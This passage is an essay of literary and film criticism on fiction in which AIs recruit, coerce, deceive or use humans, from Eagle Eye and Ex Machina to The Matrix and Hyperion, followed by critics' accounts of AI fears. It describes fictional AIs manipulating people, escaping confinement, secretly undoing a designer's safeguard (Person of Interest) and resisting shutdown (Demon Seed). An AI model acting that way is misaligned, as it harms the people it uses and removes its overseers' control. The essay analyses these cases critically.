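In D. J. Caruso's film *Eagle Eye* (2008), a Pentagon intelligence-gathering computer called ARIIA advises the government to call off an attack in Balochistan. The government goes ahead, and the botched operation leads to the deaths of American citizens. ARIIA concludes that it must protect the people from their leaders. It quotes the Declaration of Independence on the right to abolish a destructive government, and plans to blow up the President and his successors during the State of the Union address. It intends the defence secretary, who had agreed with its advice, to survive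 and take over.

Ethan Shaw, an Air Force officer who monitored ARIIA, blocked the plan with a biometric lock. ARIIA killed him by causing a car crash, but the lock still requires his biometrics. ARIIA therefore needs his identical twin, Jerry, who works in a copy shop, to open it.

In *Eagle Eye*, Jerry comes home from his brother's funeral to find a large sum in his bank account and his flat full of weapons. ARIIA, an AI with a woman's voice, phones to tell him that the FBI is about to arrest him and he must run. He doesn't believe it, and the FBI arrests him. ARIIA then arranges his escape. His refusal has barely hindered it, and the planted evidence now has much the same effect on him as the toxin sacs have on Case in *Neuromancer*. Jerry can't safely go to the police, so he may as well do what ARIIA tells him.

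In the film *Eagle Eye* (2008), the military computer ARIIA forces Jerry Shaw to work with Rachel Holloman, a single mother whose son Sam is on a train to Washington with his school band. ARIIA threatens to kill Sam if she disobeys. It guides the pair across the country through phones and traffic lights, giving one instruction at a time. When another man it has coerced tries to walk away, it brings down a power line on him.

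Other people carry out single steps of the plan. A gem cutter sets a crystal in a necklace without knowing that the crystal is an explosive. Another man fits its sound-activated trigger into Sam's trumpet. Rachel will wear the necklace to the Capitol, and Sam will set it off by playing for the President. Each person knows too little to give much away. Sam can't refuse to take part because he doesn't know that he has been recruited.

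Rachel eventually refuses an order. Once Jerry has opened the lock, ARIIA tells her to shoot him because he could close it again, and she can't do it, but another of its agents takes her on to the next stage anyway. ARIIA could control Rachel by threatening her son, but its threats also gave her and Jerry reason to turn on it. Jerry forces his way into the Capitol and fires a gun into the air to stop the concert. The Secret Service shoots him, but he survives.

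Steven Spielberg got the idea for the film from Asimov's short story "All the Troubles of the World" (1958). In that story, a boy asks Multivac, a computer that manages most of the world's affairs, how he can help his father, who is under house arrest. Multivac gives him instructions that, if followed, would destroy Multivac, which is tired of humanity's troubles and wants to die. In the film, too, a person follows a computer's directions without knowing what they will lead to, but this computer wants a change of government.

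Caruso thought the film would work in 2008 because technology had caught up with Spielberg's idea. Everybody now carried a BlackBerry, he said, and "we think we're constantly being tracked". His explanation is better evidence of a fear than the plot alone, but the fear is of being tracked by phone, which a government could do without a rebellious computer.

### Caleb and his two recruiters in *Ex Machina*

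ARIIA has to threaten Jerry and Rachel because neither wants to help it, whereas the machine in Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014) finds a willing helper.

Caleb Smith, a programmer at the search-engine company Blue Book, wins a staff contest for a week at the remote house of its chief executive, Nathan Bateman. After Caleb signs a non-disclosure agreement, Nathan introduces him to Ava, a robot with a woman's face, and asks him to judge whether she can really think. Nathan in fact chose Caleb for his emotional profile, expecting that he would want to help Ava escape. The real test is whether Ava can manipulate a human into letting her out. Caleb later asks whether Nathan based her face on his pornography searches, and Nathan doesn't deny it.

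Nathan, as Caleb's employer, has therefore already used him as a means before Ava first speaks to him, through a signed agreement and a false job description.

In *Ex Machina*, Nathan keeps Ava, an AI, locked in. She can cause power cuts that shut off his cameras, but the doors lock whenever the power fails. To escape, she needs somebody who can change how the doors work, and Caleb is a programmer. She asks about his life, puts on clothes for him and describes the busy city intersection where she would like to watch people. During the power cuts, she warns him not to trust Nathan.

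Much of what Ava tells Caleb in *Ex Machina* is true. Nathan does lie to him. Caleb finds footage of the earlier female robots Nathan held captive, and learns that Nathan plans to wipe Ava's memory. But he can't check whether Ava cares about him. He offers to get her out, and thinks of reprogramming the doors to open when the power fails. He changes them earlier than he tells Ava he will, because he suspects that Nathan is listening. This precaution defeats Nathan, and Caleb probably wouldn't have taken it if he had been acting under threat and doing only what he was told.

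Caleb can refuse without the terrible consequences Case and Rachel would face. But he thinks he is deciding whether to rescue someone who will leave with him. Ava kills Nathan with the help of Kyoko, another of his robots, covers herself in artificial skin from older models and walks out, leaving Caleb locked inside. She takes the helicopter meant for him and goes to the intersection she wanted to see.

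Garland doesn't explain why Ava abandons Caleb at the end of *Ex Machina*. Locking him in makes her safer, since he is the only living person who knows what she is, and he is no longer useful to her. Or she may see him as one of her jailers, because he came to the house to test her, which would make the ending partly a robot rebellion. Her earlier use of him is easier to classify, because she needed him only as a way out, and a key card that opened every door would have served her just as well.

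Ava's success shows that she can predict what a lonely man will do. Nathan believes it also shows that she is conscious, but a machine might be able to make such predictions without having any experiences. Garland was partly interested in this question. A friend with expertise in neuroscience had argued that machines could never be sentient, and Garland began reading to find his own answer. The film's origins don't by themselves suggest that he feared what such machines would do to people.

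### Followers, operatives and believers

The machine in Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006) is a program that follows prewritten scripts, not an intelligent machine. Matthew Sobol, a computer game designer, wrote the scripts before dying of brain cancer, and the publication of his obituary activates the program. The Daemon first kills two programmers who had unknowingly helped to build it. It then secretly takes over hundreds of companies, which give it money and a legal front, and uses them to recruit human operatives.

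The Daemon recruits people by offering them things they already want. Brian Gragg, an identity thief and keen gamer, joins by beating a hidden, deadly level of one of Sobol's games, and becomes one of the Daemon's most powerful operatives. Anji Anderson, a reporter who has just lost her job, gets important stories. Charles Mosely, a convicted killer, gets out of prison with a new identity. His one request is for the Daemon to find and protect his missing son, and it places the boy with some of its agents. This is a generous reward, but it also puts Mosely's son under the Daemon's control.

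These recruits know they are working for a dead man's program and join willingly, but Peter Sebeck, the detective on the case, does not. The Daemon frames him as its creator, fakes his death after the state sentences him to be executed, and then gives him the task of proving that humanity deserves to be free of it. As with Ash in *Alien*, the trouble comes from what the owner wanted, and since Sobol is dead, nobody can persuade him to change the order.

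The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) has two machines that recruit people, and viewers are clearly meant to trust one of them. Harold Finch built the Machine for the US government to predict terrorist attacks from surveillance data. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government considers irrelevant. Finch has the Machine send him the social security number of someone involved in each case, without revealing whether that person is the victim or the killer. He hires John Reese, a former CIA officer living on the streets, to find out which and intervene, telling him that he needs "a purpose" and, more specifically, "a job."

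Reese knows why he is doing the work, though he knows little about each case, and he can refuse. In the 2014 episode "Death Benefit", the Machine gives the team the number of a congressman whose support will help launch a rival system, Samaritan. They come to believe that it wants them to kill him, and they refuse. The Machine doesn't punish them, but Samaritan is soon running.

Samaritan's chief human ally, John Greer, brings it online and asks what its commands are for him. He serves it because he believes that it will rule better than people do. Samaritan finds other recruits with an online puzzle, much as the Daemon does with a game. It coerces unwilling people. In the episode "6,741", it holds Sameen Shaw, one of Finch's operatives, prisoner and runs simulations to break her. In the 6,741st, she escapes, rejoins her friends and finally shoots herself rather than lead Samaritan to them.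 Her refusals don't stop Samaritan, because it can always run another simulation.

In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), an AI known as the Entity can falsify almost anything that reaches people through a screen or a radio. It sinks a Russian submarine by showing the crew an enemy that isn't there, and it imitates a colleague's voice to send the hero, Ethan Hunt, the wrong way. Its main human agent, Gabriel, knows he is serving an AI and trusts its predictions. The Entity predicts that his assassin, Paris, will betray him because Hunt spared her life. Gabriel stabs her, and she then helps Hunt.

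By *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity has discarded Gabriel, but a cult of believers has formed around it, with members inside governments and armed forces. It intends to start a nuclear war and survive in an isolated data vault in South Africa. It can't get into the vault without help, so it tries to make Hunt help by showing him the destruction it says will follow if he doesn't. Hunt can refuse, but the Entity has made refusing look as dangerous as obeying.

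### How the levers compare

The same machine may use different levers on different people, so it makes more sense to compare recruits than machines.

| Recruit | Lever | What the recruit knows | Is refusal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case, *Neuromancer* | A cure, then a threat to his body | First the front man, later the machine, never the outcome | Only if he accepts being crippled again |
| Molly, *Neuromancer* | Payment and pride | Much the same as Case | Apparently |
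| Rachel, *Eagle Eye* | A threat to her child | One instruction at a time | Only by risking her son's life |
| Sam, *Eagle Eye* | False information | Nothing | No, since he doesn't know there is anything to refuse |
| Caleb, *Ex Machina* | Affection | Who wants his help, but not that she will abandon him | Yes |
| Mosely, *Daemon* | Freedom and his son's safety | That he serves a dead man's program | At first, but the program's agents then have his son |
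| Reese, *Person of Interest* | Belief in the work, and a job | The purpose, but few details | Yes |
| Gabriel, *Mission: Impossible* | Belief in the machine's predictions | What he serves | Probably, though he doesn't want to |

Payment, threats and deception each have a weakness. A recruit who works for money may accept a better offer, and a machine with no legal standing can't easily promise to pay later. A machine that relies on threats has to watch its recruits constantly. In *Neuromancer*, Case and Molly begin investigating Armitage almost as soon as they meet, and in *Eagle Eye*, Jerry and Rachel turn against ARIIA when they get the chance. Deception can fail as soon as somebody checks the false information, which is why ARIIA keeps its recruits moving and why Samaritan, in *Person of Interest*, keeps Shaw in a simulation where anything she checks is also false.

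Recruits who act out of affection or belief need much less supervision, because they want the machine to succeed and will solve problems on its behalf. But only suitable people can be recruited this way. Ava probably could not have charmed Molly. Nathan made Ava's task much easier by selecting Caleb, and Samaritan and the Daemon both screen applicants before relying on them.

Human blackmailers, cult leaders and spies use the same methods, and they were common in fiction long before computers. Gibson said that the pulp crime story at the core of *Neuromancer* was essential for keeping his readers' attention, and he named the detective writer Dashiell Hammett as an influence. Crews in crime fiction often work through an intermediary for a client they have never met, and Gibson made the client an AI. Ava also has much in common with the femme fatale of film noir. Stories like these may therefore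 express a fear of AI, but they may also be older plots with an AI in a role that used to be human.

The plots are also easier to believe because the machines use familiar methods. A machine needs no body to send a message, and real AI agents have already tried to influence people. The fictional machines mostly add knowledge of their targets. ARIIA can listen to nearly everyone, so it knows whom each person would do anything to protect.

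### What separates recruitment from employment

Armitage tells Case that he is "hiring" him. Taciuch's *Neuromancer Part 2*, a set of course notes from George Mason University, describes the poison as blackmail, but also calls everyone in Armitage's crew a freelancer. Both descriptions are fair. An employee normally knows who the employer is and roughly what the work involves, is paid, can leave, and can sue if the employer cheats. Case is paid but can't leave. Molly apparently can, though at first she doesn't know who is paying her.

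In *Person of Interest*, Finch programmed the Machine to delete its memories every night because he worried about what his creation might become. The 2013 episode "Zero Day" reveals that the Machine has invented a businessman, Ernest Thornhill, and set up a company in his name. The staff spend their days typing in pages of code, which are the memories that the Machine printed out before the deletion. They have ordinary office jobs, and as far as we know they are paid and can resign. But they have no idea that they are working for a computer, or that they are undoing the main safeguard its designer gave it.

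A good test of whether the Machine wrongs these typists is whether they would still have agreed if they had known what their employer was hiding, and whether they could leave once they found out. Asking only whether they knew the purpose of their work would be too strict, because plenty of people process documents for reasons nobody has explained to them. Some of the typists might have stayed if they had known, but others would surely have objected to helping a surveillance system escape its designer's control. Caleb would presumably not have helped Ava if he had known that she would leave him locked in.

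ARIIA tells Jerry and Rachel that it has "activated" them, under what it takes to be a constitutional power to recruit civilians for the national defence. This is closer to conscription, which many governments practise and which doesn't require individual consent, than to employment. But courts and elected representatives can challenge a real draft, whereas ARIIA reports to nobody and is trying to kill the government it claims to defend.

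An ordinary job does not reliably protect characters in these stories from being used. The crew in *Alien* had contracts, and so did Caleb in *Ex Machina*. If these stories frighten people who have jobs, part of the fear may be about what any employer, human or machine, can hide from them.

### Why audiences approve of some of these machines

The Machine in *Person of Interest* spies on everyone in the country, lies to its typists and seems willing to have a congressman killed. Yet the series presents it as a hero, and Samaritan, which has much the same abilities, as a tyrant. One reason is that the Machine accepts it when people refuse. Another is a lesson from Finch, shown in a flashback in the episode "If-Then-Else" (2015). After teaching the Machine to play chess, he warns it not to treat life as a chess game, because people are not pieces and no person is worth more than another. Few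 stories state the objection to using people as means so directly. Viewers also see the Machine save somebody in most episodes, whereas the public rarely sees real surveillance systems save anyone.

The machine's situation also creates sympathy. Ava is a prisoner whose captor intends to erase her, and many viewers would forgive a human prisoner for flirting with a visitor to escape. They might find it harder to forgive her for leaving him locked in. Wintermute is also, in a sense, a captive, and *Neuromancer* is a heist story. Readers of heist stories generally want the job to succeed, even when they don't know what the client will do with the proceeds.

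A machine's goal seems to affect how audiences judge it less than one might expect, and their judgment may depend heavily on which of its victims they get to know. ARIIA was right about Balochistan, and it acts to protect citizens from reckless leaders, which is a better reason than Wintermute can give. But the audience sees it threaten a child on a train, and after that its reasons hardly count. Wintermute actually kills a child, but Gibson has Molly report the killing briefly, long after it happened.

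A machine that gives no reasons is probably the hardest to like. In an NZ Herald article about AI villains, Dana Calacci, a professor of human-centred AI at Penn State University, compares AI to the killer in the *Halloween* films, whose motive nobody explains. She calls the effect "eerie", a word she borrows from the critic Mark Fisher. The Entity fits this description well, since the films reveal little about what it wants beyond its own survival. Wintermute fits less well. It can't explain its purpose either, but it chats to Case, apologises to him and makes jokes, which may make it seem less alien than it is.

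People's responses to these stories also depend on their own attitudes. In the same article, the historian Margaret O'Mara says that decades of films about malicious machines have alarmed most of the public, while science fiction has helped make many people in Silicon Valley optimistic about technology. Some technologists even draw inspiration from cautionary tales. The article gives the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who talks about *Her* (2013) as a model for real AI, although its main character drifts away from other people as he becomes absorbed in an AI companion. The companion doesn't recruit anybody for a plot, but a viewer who admires it might well be charmed by Ava too.

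*Person of Interest* can guarantee that the Machine's numbers are genuine, and viewers know whether the Machine or Samaritan is sending Reese to a stranger's door. Someone who got such a call in real life, from a voice that seemed to know everything about them, would have no reliable way to tell which system was calling.

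## Stories in which machines use human bodies as material

Case, Rachel and Caleb have to do a job for the machines that recruit them, so they can refuse, do it badly or change sides. Other fictional machines want a womb, body heat or a few moments of somebody's brain. These machines need much less cooperation, and in some of these stories the people don't know that a machine is using them.

### Butler's clover and bees

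The narrator of Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) reaches a remote country whose people destroyed most of their machinery centuries ago, and he gets into trouble for carrying a watch. He later obtains "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded them to destroy it, and translates parts of the treatise over three chapters.

The treatise's unnamed writer admits that existing machines are harmless, but he fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". Animals and plants change slowly, while machines have advanced far in a thousand years and may have millions more in which to develop. He therefore wants people to destroy the more advanced machines while they still can.

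The writer answers the objection that machines cannot breed by comparing them to red clover, which has a reproductive system even though it needs a bumblebee to carry its pollen. The bee is part of that system, and people are part of the machines' system in the same way, since machines make other machines with human help. The bee doesn't know it is helping the clover reproduce. It comes for nectar, much as a factory owner builds engines for profit.

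Machines also use human senses. When one locomotive whistles and another backs away, the second has in effect heard the warning through its driver's ears. Miners, coal merchants and sailors fetch the engines' food, and stokers feed it to them. The writer wonders whether more people already tend machines than tend other people, and whether humans will end up as attendants to machines or as parasites on them, like aphids.

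People who use machinery prosper, so others have to use it too, and eventually nobody can manage without it. The argument doesn't require these machines to have a goal, and nobody has given them one. The writer claims that if people lost every tool and the knowledge of how to make more, they would be extinct in six weeks. He expects the change to happen without war and too gradually to shock anyone, and he thinks the machines will probably treat people kindly, as farmers treat useful animals.

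A steam engine has no goals, so it can use people as means only in a loose sense. Consent is still a problem, because each person agrees to buy a loom or drive a train, but nobody agrees to the dependence that these decisions together produce.

The comparison with clover shows that machines can multiply through people without breeding as animals do. It doesn't show that people serve machines, because a bee that helps clover to reproduce isn't the clover's servant. People can also decide to stop building a kind of engine, as the Erewhonians did, whereas bees don't make such decisions about clover.

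Butler also supplied a rival argument. In a preface to the revised edition of *Erewhon*, he explains that the machine chapters grew out of newspaper articles, and that a second article treated machines "from a different point of view". In the pages based on that article, another Erewhonian writer argues that machines are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies, so a man with a spade has a longer forearm. The first writer won the debate, and the Erewhonians destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years.

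Butler's chapters on machines are weak evidence that he feared a machine takeover, although he clearly noticed how much people had come to rely on machinery. The part about the mangle does not read like the work of someone terrified of machines. When reviewers took the chapters for an attack on Darwin, Butler denied it and described them as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

### A computer that wants a child

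In Dean Koontz's novel *Demon Seed* (1973) and Donald Cammell's film adaptation (1977), a computer imprisons a woman in her automated house and forces her to bear its child.

In the film, Alex Harris builds the computer, Proteus IV, for corporate sponsors, and within days it finds a treatment for leukaemia. It also refuses to help mine the sea bed because of the harm to marine life. When it asks for a terminal so it can study human beings, Harris says no. It then asks when he will let it "out of this box", and he cuts the connection.

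Proteus restarts itself and finds an unused terminal in the house where Harris's estranged wife, Susan, lives. It locks the doors, closes the shutters and cuts off her communications. When a colleague of Harris's comes to check on her, it shows him a synthetic Susan who assures him she is well. He comes back, still suspicious, and Proteus kills him.

Proteus makes sperm from Susan's own cells, alters the genetic code and tells her that she will give birth in less than a month. It could use force alone, but it wants her to love the child. It threatens a young girl who is Susan's psychology patient, reminds Susan of her dead daughter and uses electrodes on her brain. She eventually gives in. Nobody can consent under those conditions, so what Proteus does to her is rape. In 1977, the *Toronto Star* used the word "rape" in its review, but the *New York Times* headlined its review "Computer Suitor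 in 'Demon Seed'", and Sydney's *Sun-Herald* wrote of the computer's "courtship".

The pregnancy makes some sense as a way for Proteus to survive. The sponsors can shut it down, and it expects that humanity will have to accept it as a human child. Omohundro predicted this kind of self-protection. But Proteus already controls a house some distance from its own hardware, so copying itself to other computers looks like an easier way to survive. It can also make sperm, redesign genes and build an incubator, so it is unclear why it needs Susan's womb as well as her cells.

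Proteus would presumably answer that the child needs a mother. If so, using Susan's body without her consent was a very bad way to get one, because it could not secure her love. When Susan first sees the child, encased in what looks like metal, she tries to destroy it. Under the casing is a copy of her dead daughter, who says "I'm alive" in Proteus's voice.

In *Demon Seed*, the computer Proteus wants to get out and live, and it treats Susan as material for having a child. Nobody ordered it to have one, so a more careful order would not have protected her. This makes the film closer to a robot rebellion story than to "The Girl in the Fireplace", where the harm comes from a careless repair order.

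*Demon Seed* could as easily express a fear of men's control over women as a fear of computers. Its story is much the same as that of Roman Polanski's *Rosemary's Baby* (1968), in which a woman's husband and neighbours arrange for her to bear the Devil's child, but with a computer as the father. One American reviewer suspected that much of the expensive science fiction was there to set up a sexual scene with the film's star, Julie Christie. If so, the film-makers may have been counting on the audience's desire as much as its fear.

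### The energy problem in *The Matrix*

Far more people know the human farm in the Wachowskis' film *The Matrix* (1999), which earned about $473 million in cinemas. Neo, a hacker, discovers that his city is a simulation and his real body is in a pod, wired to a machine. Morpheus, who leads the crew that frees him, explains that people blackened the sky during a war with the machines to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines then turned to human bodies for energy. They grow people in pods, keep their minds busy with the simulation and feed the liquefied dead to the living.

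Morpheus says that a human body produces "over 25,000 BTUs of body heat". A BTU, or British thermal unit, is about 1,055 joules, so that comes to roughly 26 million joules. He doesn't say how long it takes. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts, which is 100 joules a second, and there are 86,400 seconds in a day:

100 × 86,400 = 8.64 million joules a day, or about 2,065 kilocalories

A resting body gives off about 2,065 kilocalories of heat a day, roughly the energy in an ordinary day's diet. It would need about three days to give off the heat that Morpheus mentions in *The Matrix*. All of that heat comes from food, so even if the machines could capture every joule, they would only get back the energy they had fed in.

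In practice they would lose most of it, because heat at body temperature is a poor source of power. An engine can turn at most 1 − (*T*<sub>cold</sub> / *T*<sub>hot</sub>) of its heat into useful work, with both temperatures in kelvin, measured from absolute zero. A body is at about 310 kelvin and a mild room at 293, so the limit is about 5.5 per cent, or 5.5 watts per person. If the surroundings were at freezing point, the limit would rise to about 12 watts. A power station that burned the food directly, at a typical efficiency of one third, would produce about 33 watts. The machines would also have to use the 5.5 watts to run the pods and simulate a city.

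Feeding the dead to the living would supply very little of the food needed. The fat and protein in an adult body hold very roughly 750 million joules, enough to feed one resting person for about three months. Somebody who lived to seventy would consume the equivalent of nearly 300 bodies and leave only one. The rest of the food couldn't come from crops, because they don't grow in the dark.

Morpheus adds that the machines combine body heat with "a form of fusion". This further weakens his explanation, because machines with working fusion reactors would be better off without the people.

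In *The Matrix* (1999), Morpheus might be mistaken when he says the machines use people for power, since he knows the machines only as an enemy. In the sequel, *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), Neo tells the Architect, the program that designed the simulation, that the machines need human beings to survive. It replies that "there are levels of survival we are prepared to accept". Perhaps people are a convenience, or the machines keep them for a reason that nobody in the films explains. Viewers can make the story consistent this way, but only by giving up the idea that people are a sensible source of power.

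If the machines in the Matrix films needed only heat, they could use cows instead of people. A cow gives off several times as much heat as a person and doesn't need a simulated city to keep it quiet. Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, tells Morpheus that the first version was a perfect world, that nobody would accept it and that "entire crops were lost". According to the Architect, a later version worked because nearly everyone accepted it as long as they had a choice, even one they were barely aware of. To keep using human bodies, the machines have to look after people's minds and even imitate consent.

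One character, Cypher, gives real consent. He is a member of Morpheus's crew who is tired of cold rooms and bad food, and he offers to betray the others if the machines will put him back in the simulation with no memory of having left. Because he knows what the pods are, the machines would not be using him as a means in the way they use everyone else. He is, however, willing to let other people die in exchange for his place.

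The energy problem probably doesn't make the film less frightening, because few viewers calculate the energy balance while watching. But it matters a good deal to anyone who offers the film as a prediction. Machines able to win a war against humanity could presumably work out that they can burn the food for energy instead of feeding it to people, so instrumental reasoning gives them no reason to build this farm.

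### Brains on loan in the *Hyperion* novels

In Dan Simmons's four *Hyperion* novels (1989–1997), the machines want human brains for computing. A brain uses about 20 of a resting body's 100 watts, and its computing is much harder to replace than its heat.

In *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), the TechnoCore is a civilisation of AIs that broke away from human control long before the story begins. It manages the farcasters, portals through which people step instantly from one planet to another. The Hegemony, a government of more than 200 worlds, relies on these portals. Its leader, Meina Gladstone, learns that the Core lives inside the farcaster network. Whenever people go through a portal, the Core uses their brains for its own computing.

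The Core chose its own goal. According to Shmoop's *The TechnoCore*, the Core can predict 98.9995 per cent of human events for up to two centuries ahead, and it hopes to build an Ultimate Intelligence that will know the rest. Of its three factions, the Stables like people, the Volatiles don't, and the Ultimates care only about the project. An AI from any of them could use a traveller's brain, so the practice alone doesn't show how the Core feels about humanity.

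Simmons's Core uses people more sensibly than the machines in *The Matrix* do. Travellers feed themselves, bring up their own children and walk into the portals of their own accord, so the Core needs almost no resources of its own to use their brains for computing. But neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and a civilisation that can join planets together ought to be able to build something faster. Simmons therefore has to assume that brains can do something useful that the Core's own hardware can't.

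The travellers agree to the journey but don't know about the loan. If the Core had asked, many might have said yes, since they notice no harm and can cross the galaxy in a step. The typists in *Person of Interest* are in a similar position, but they know they are working.

The Core does people greater harm in the two later novels, set almost three centuries afterwards. It has secretly allied with the Catholic Church and provides it with cruciforms, cross-shaped parasites that attach to people's bodies and bring them back to life after death. Most people accept one gladly. Raul Endymion, the narrator, eventually learns that the Core kills people when it needs more processing power from their brains.

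People can refuse a cruciform, but then they die for good. Getting rid of one is much worse. In the first novel, the priest Paul Duré finds that his cannot be cut out, so he fixes himself to a tree that discharges electricity and spends years burning, dying and reviving there before the cruciform falls away.

Gladstone can stop the Core from using travellers' brains only by destroying the farcasters. She gives the order, the worlds that depended on them fall into chaos, and rioters kill her. Butler's writer had guessed that people deprived of all their machines would last six weeks, and the Hegemony's citizens similarly discover how badly they need the farcasters by losing them. The Core never had to threaten them with this loss, because they had arranged their lives around the farcasters long before anyone knew of a reason to give them up.

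Simmons was a schoolteacher when he began the story, and he told it to his pupils in instalments. He later took an interest in the subject outside fiction. When asked about people and their autonomous creations, he recommended Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, a book about machines and living systems that he had acknowledged in the last novel. But Kelly's book came out after *The Fall of Hyperion*, so it can't have been the source of the brain-borrowing. Palmer (1999), in *Galactic Empires and the Contemporary Extravaganza*, calls galactic-empire fiction "adolescent" and "cheerfully anachronistic", but thinks that Simmons used it to reflect on the world of his own time. The Hegemony's reliance on its portals fits that reading well, whether or not Simmons was worried about AI when he invented them.

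### What recruitment plots leave out

The machines in the recruitment plots want people to act, which leaves those people a little power. Rachel won't shoot Jerry, and Caleb changes the doors earlier than he said he would. Susan has far less power, because the pregnancy continues whatever she does. The people in the pods don't know there is anything to refuse. They have lost bodily autonomy, the ability to decide what happens to one's own body, and courage or cleverness can't restore it unless somebody else frees them.

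Unlike many recruits, these victims are also blameless. The Turing police could accuse Case of betraying his species because he took the job and wanted it, but nobody could reasonably accuse Susan, or a sleeper in a pod, of helping the machines. Recruitment plots can therefore play on the fear of doing something terrible for a machine, while these stories give people more reason to fear what a machine will do to them.

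The poison sacs in *Neuromancer* fall somewhere between the two. They violate Case's body, but only to make sure he works, and he could leave if he could prove they were empty. Duré, by contrast, knows exactly what is attached to him in *Hyperion*, but knowing doesn't help him.

Butler's treatise and the farcaster story also describe a dependence on machines that nobody chose. Unlike a recruit, who can usually remember the phone call or the job offer, the Hegemony's citizens could not name the day they came to depend on portals, because the dependence grew gradually over many convenient journeys. A single person who stopped using the portals would only be stuck on one planet. The whole society has to act to end the arrangement, and doing so destroys the Hegemony's civilisation.

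People can fear being used as material, or depending on machines, without any AI being involved. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go* (2005), humans raise clones and take their organs, and no machine plays a part in the decision. Most people already depend on an electricity grid that they never agreed to rely on and could not easily live without, and the grid has no goals. If a reader of *Erewhon* feels uneasy about that dependence, the unease is at least about something real, and it would be just as reasonable if no machine ever developed goals of its own.

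## What fears critics find in these stories

Critics who write about dangerous machines in fiction usually assume that the stories reveal what people feared at the time. Many start from "The Imagination of Disaster", the American critic Susan Sontag's 1965 essay on the previous fifteen years of science-fiction films about monsters, invaders and radiation. Slate (2013) quotes her claim that people live under the threat of two opposite fates, "unremitting banality and inconceivable terror". She thought the films helped with the first by taking viewers out of their dull lives into dangers that ended happily at the last minute, and with the second by making an unbearable prospect feel normal.

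That prospect was nuclear war. People who could hardly bear to think about the bomb could watch a monster flatten a city and scientists kill it, then go home. A film could therefore be evidence of a fear it never mentioned. According to PopMatters' *The Imagination of Disaster 2.0*, Sontag thought the films raised valid concerns and then disposed of them with formulaic endings. SOAS's *Media MA student reflects on media spectacle and crisis* notes her objection to their "dispassionate, aesthetic view of destruction and violence".

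Sontag also noticed that films had changed what they treated as the danger inside human beings. In *King Kong* it had been the animal, but in the newer films it was the possibility of being turned into something like a machine. In *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956), calm, unfeeling copies grown in pods replace the people of a small town. The film has no computers, but a critic using Sontag's method can still find in it a fear of becoming machine-like, and could just as easily find that a film about a computer expresses some other fear.

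Sontag had an easier task because the bomb existed and everyone knew people feared it. But when Kubrick released *2001* in 1968, no computer could do what HAL does. Critics of AI stories have therefore had to argue about which fear, if any, the stories express.

### Fear of the made thing

Asimov used the term "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, for the fear that an artificial being will turn on its maker. Many of his human characters suffer from it. In "Robbie", a mother wants to get rid of her daughter's robot nursemaid because it has no soul and nobody knows what it may be thinking, although it has never done anything wrong. Asimov considered the fear irrational and meant the Three Laws partly as an answer to it.

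The main argument for this explanation is that the fear is much older than the machines. People told stories about the golem, a clay figure brought to life by incantations, long before any device could play a game or hold a conversation, so experience of such devices can't have taught them to be afraid. In *God and Golem, Inc*, his short 1964 book on cybernetics and religion, Wiener remarked that many people felt about his field what their ancestors had felt about sorcery. He thought that two centuries earlier the Inquisition would have condemned a scholar who claimed to make machines that learned or reproduced. He also thought that being compared with a machine hurt people's pride even more than Darwin's comparison with an ape. If he was right, people are offended that such a machine is made at all, whatever it goes on to do.

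Shelley's novel is an awkward source for the complex, however. Her creature starts out gentle and turns violent only after Victor Frankenstein abandons it and everyone it approaches drives it away. A reader could reasonably conclude that people should take care of what they make. Calling the fear a "complex" also implies, before any argument, that the frightened person is wrong. In Asimov's own "The Evitable Conflict", the Society for Humanity distrusts the Machines, and if Susan Calvin is right, the Machines are secretly ruining its members' careers.

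Of the stories about machines that use people, *Demon Seed* fits the Frankenstein pattern best. Shelley's creature asks its maker, Victor, for a mate. Victor begins to make one but destroys it unfinished, and the creature kills Victor's bride on their wedding night. Proteus, the film's AI, asks its maker, Harris, for a terminal. Harris refuses, and Proteus forces Harris's wife to bear its child. The resemblance is close enough that the film may draw more on Shelley than on the computers of 1977.

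The clockwork droids in "The Girl in the Fireplace" fit the Frankenstein complex badly. They have no quarrel with whoever built them, and the episode never shows that person. The concept explains robot rebellions well, but it explains little about a machine that kills people during an ordinary repair.

### Fear of getting what one asked for

Wiener worried more about obedient machines than rebellious ones, and he took his examples from old tales about magic. In Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a lazy boy enchants a broom to fetch water and can't remember the words that stop it. He is close to drowning when the sorcerer comes home. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a couple acquire a charm that grants three wishes, and they wish for £200. A visitor from the factory where their son works then tells them that the machinery has killed him and that the company, while admitting no responsibility,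 is offering them £200. They wish him back, but when something knocks at the door in the dark, they use the last wish to make it go away.

Wiener described the magic in these tales as literal-minded. It grants what people ask for, which may not be what they meant or should have asked for. He expected the same of automation. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the later book, a machine ordered to win a war game does so by exterminating its own side, because nobody included survival in the definition of victory.

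Wiener feared both careless wording and loss of control. His case is strong because it requires no malice and very little intelligence from the machine, and because he explained why machines would make an old problem worse. People seldom state a wish perfectly, so they rely on feedback, checking their progress and turning back when something looks wrong. They lose the chance to turn back if a machine acts too fast for anyone to follow, or if nobody can inspect it until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-regulating car unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree. He also doubted that failsafe devices would be enough, since engineers can only build them against dangers they have already recognised.

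Researchers on AI safety still use such tales. Stuart Russell likes to cite King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and then could not eat. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, used Disney's version of the apprentice in *Ensuring Smarter-than-Human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017). He gave the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, which looks like an instruction to stop at the brim. But a broom that maximises its expected score can always be a little surer. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent certain that the cauldron is full. Its expected score is

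0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

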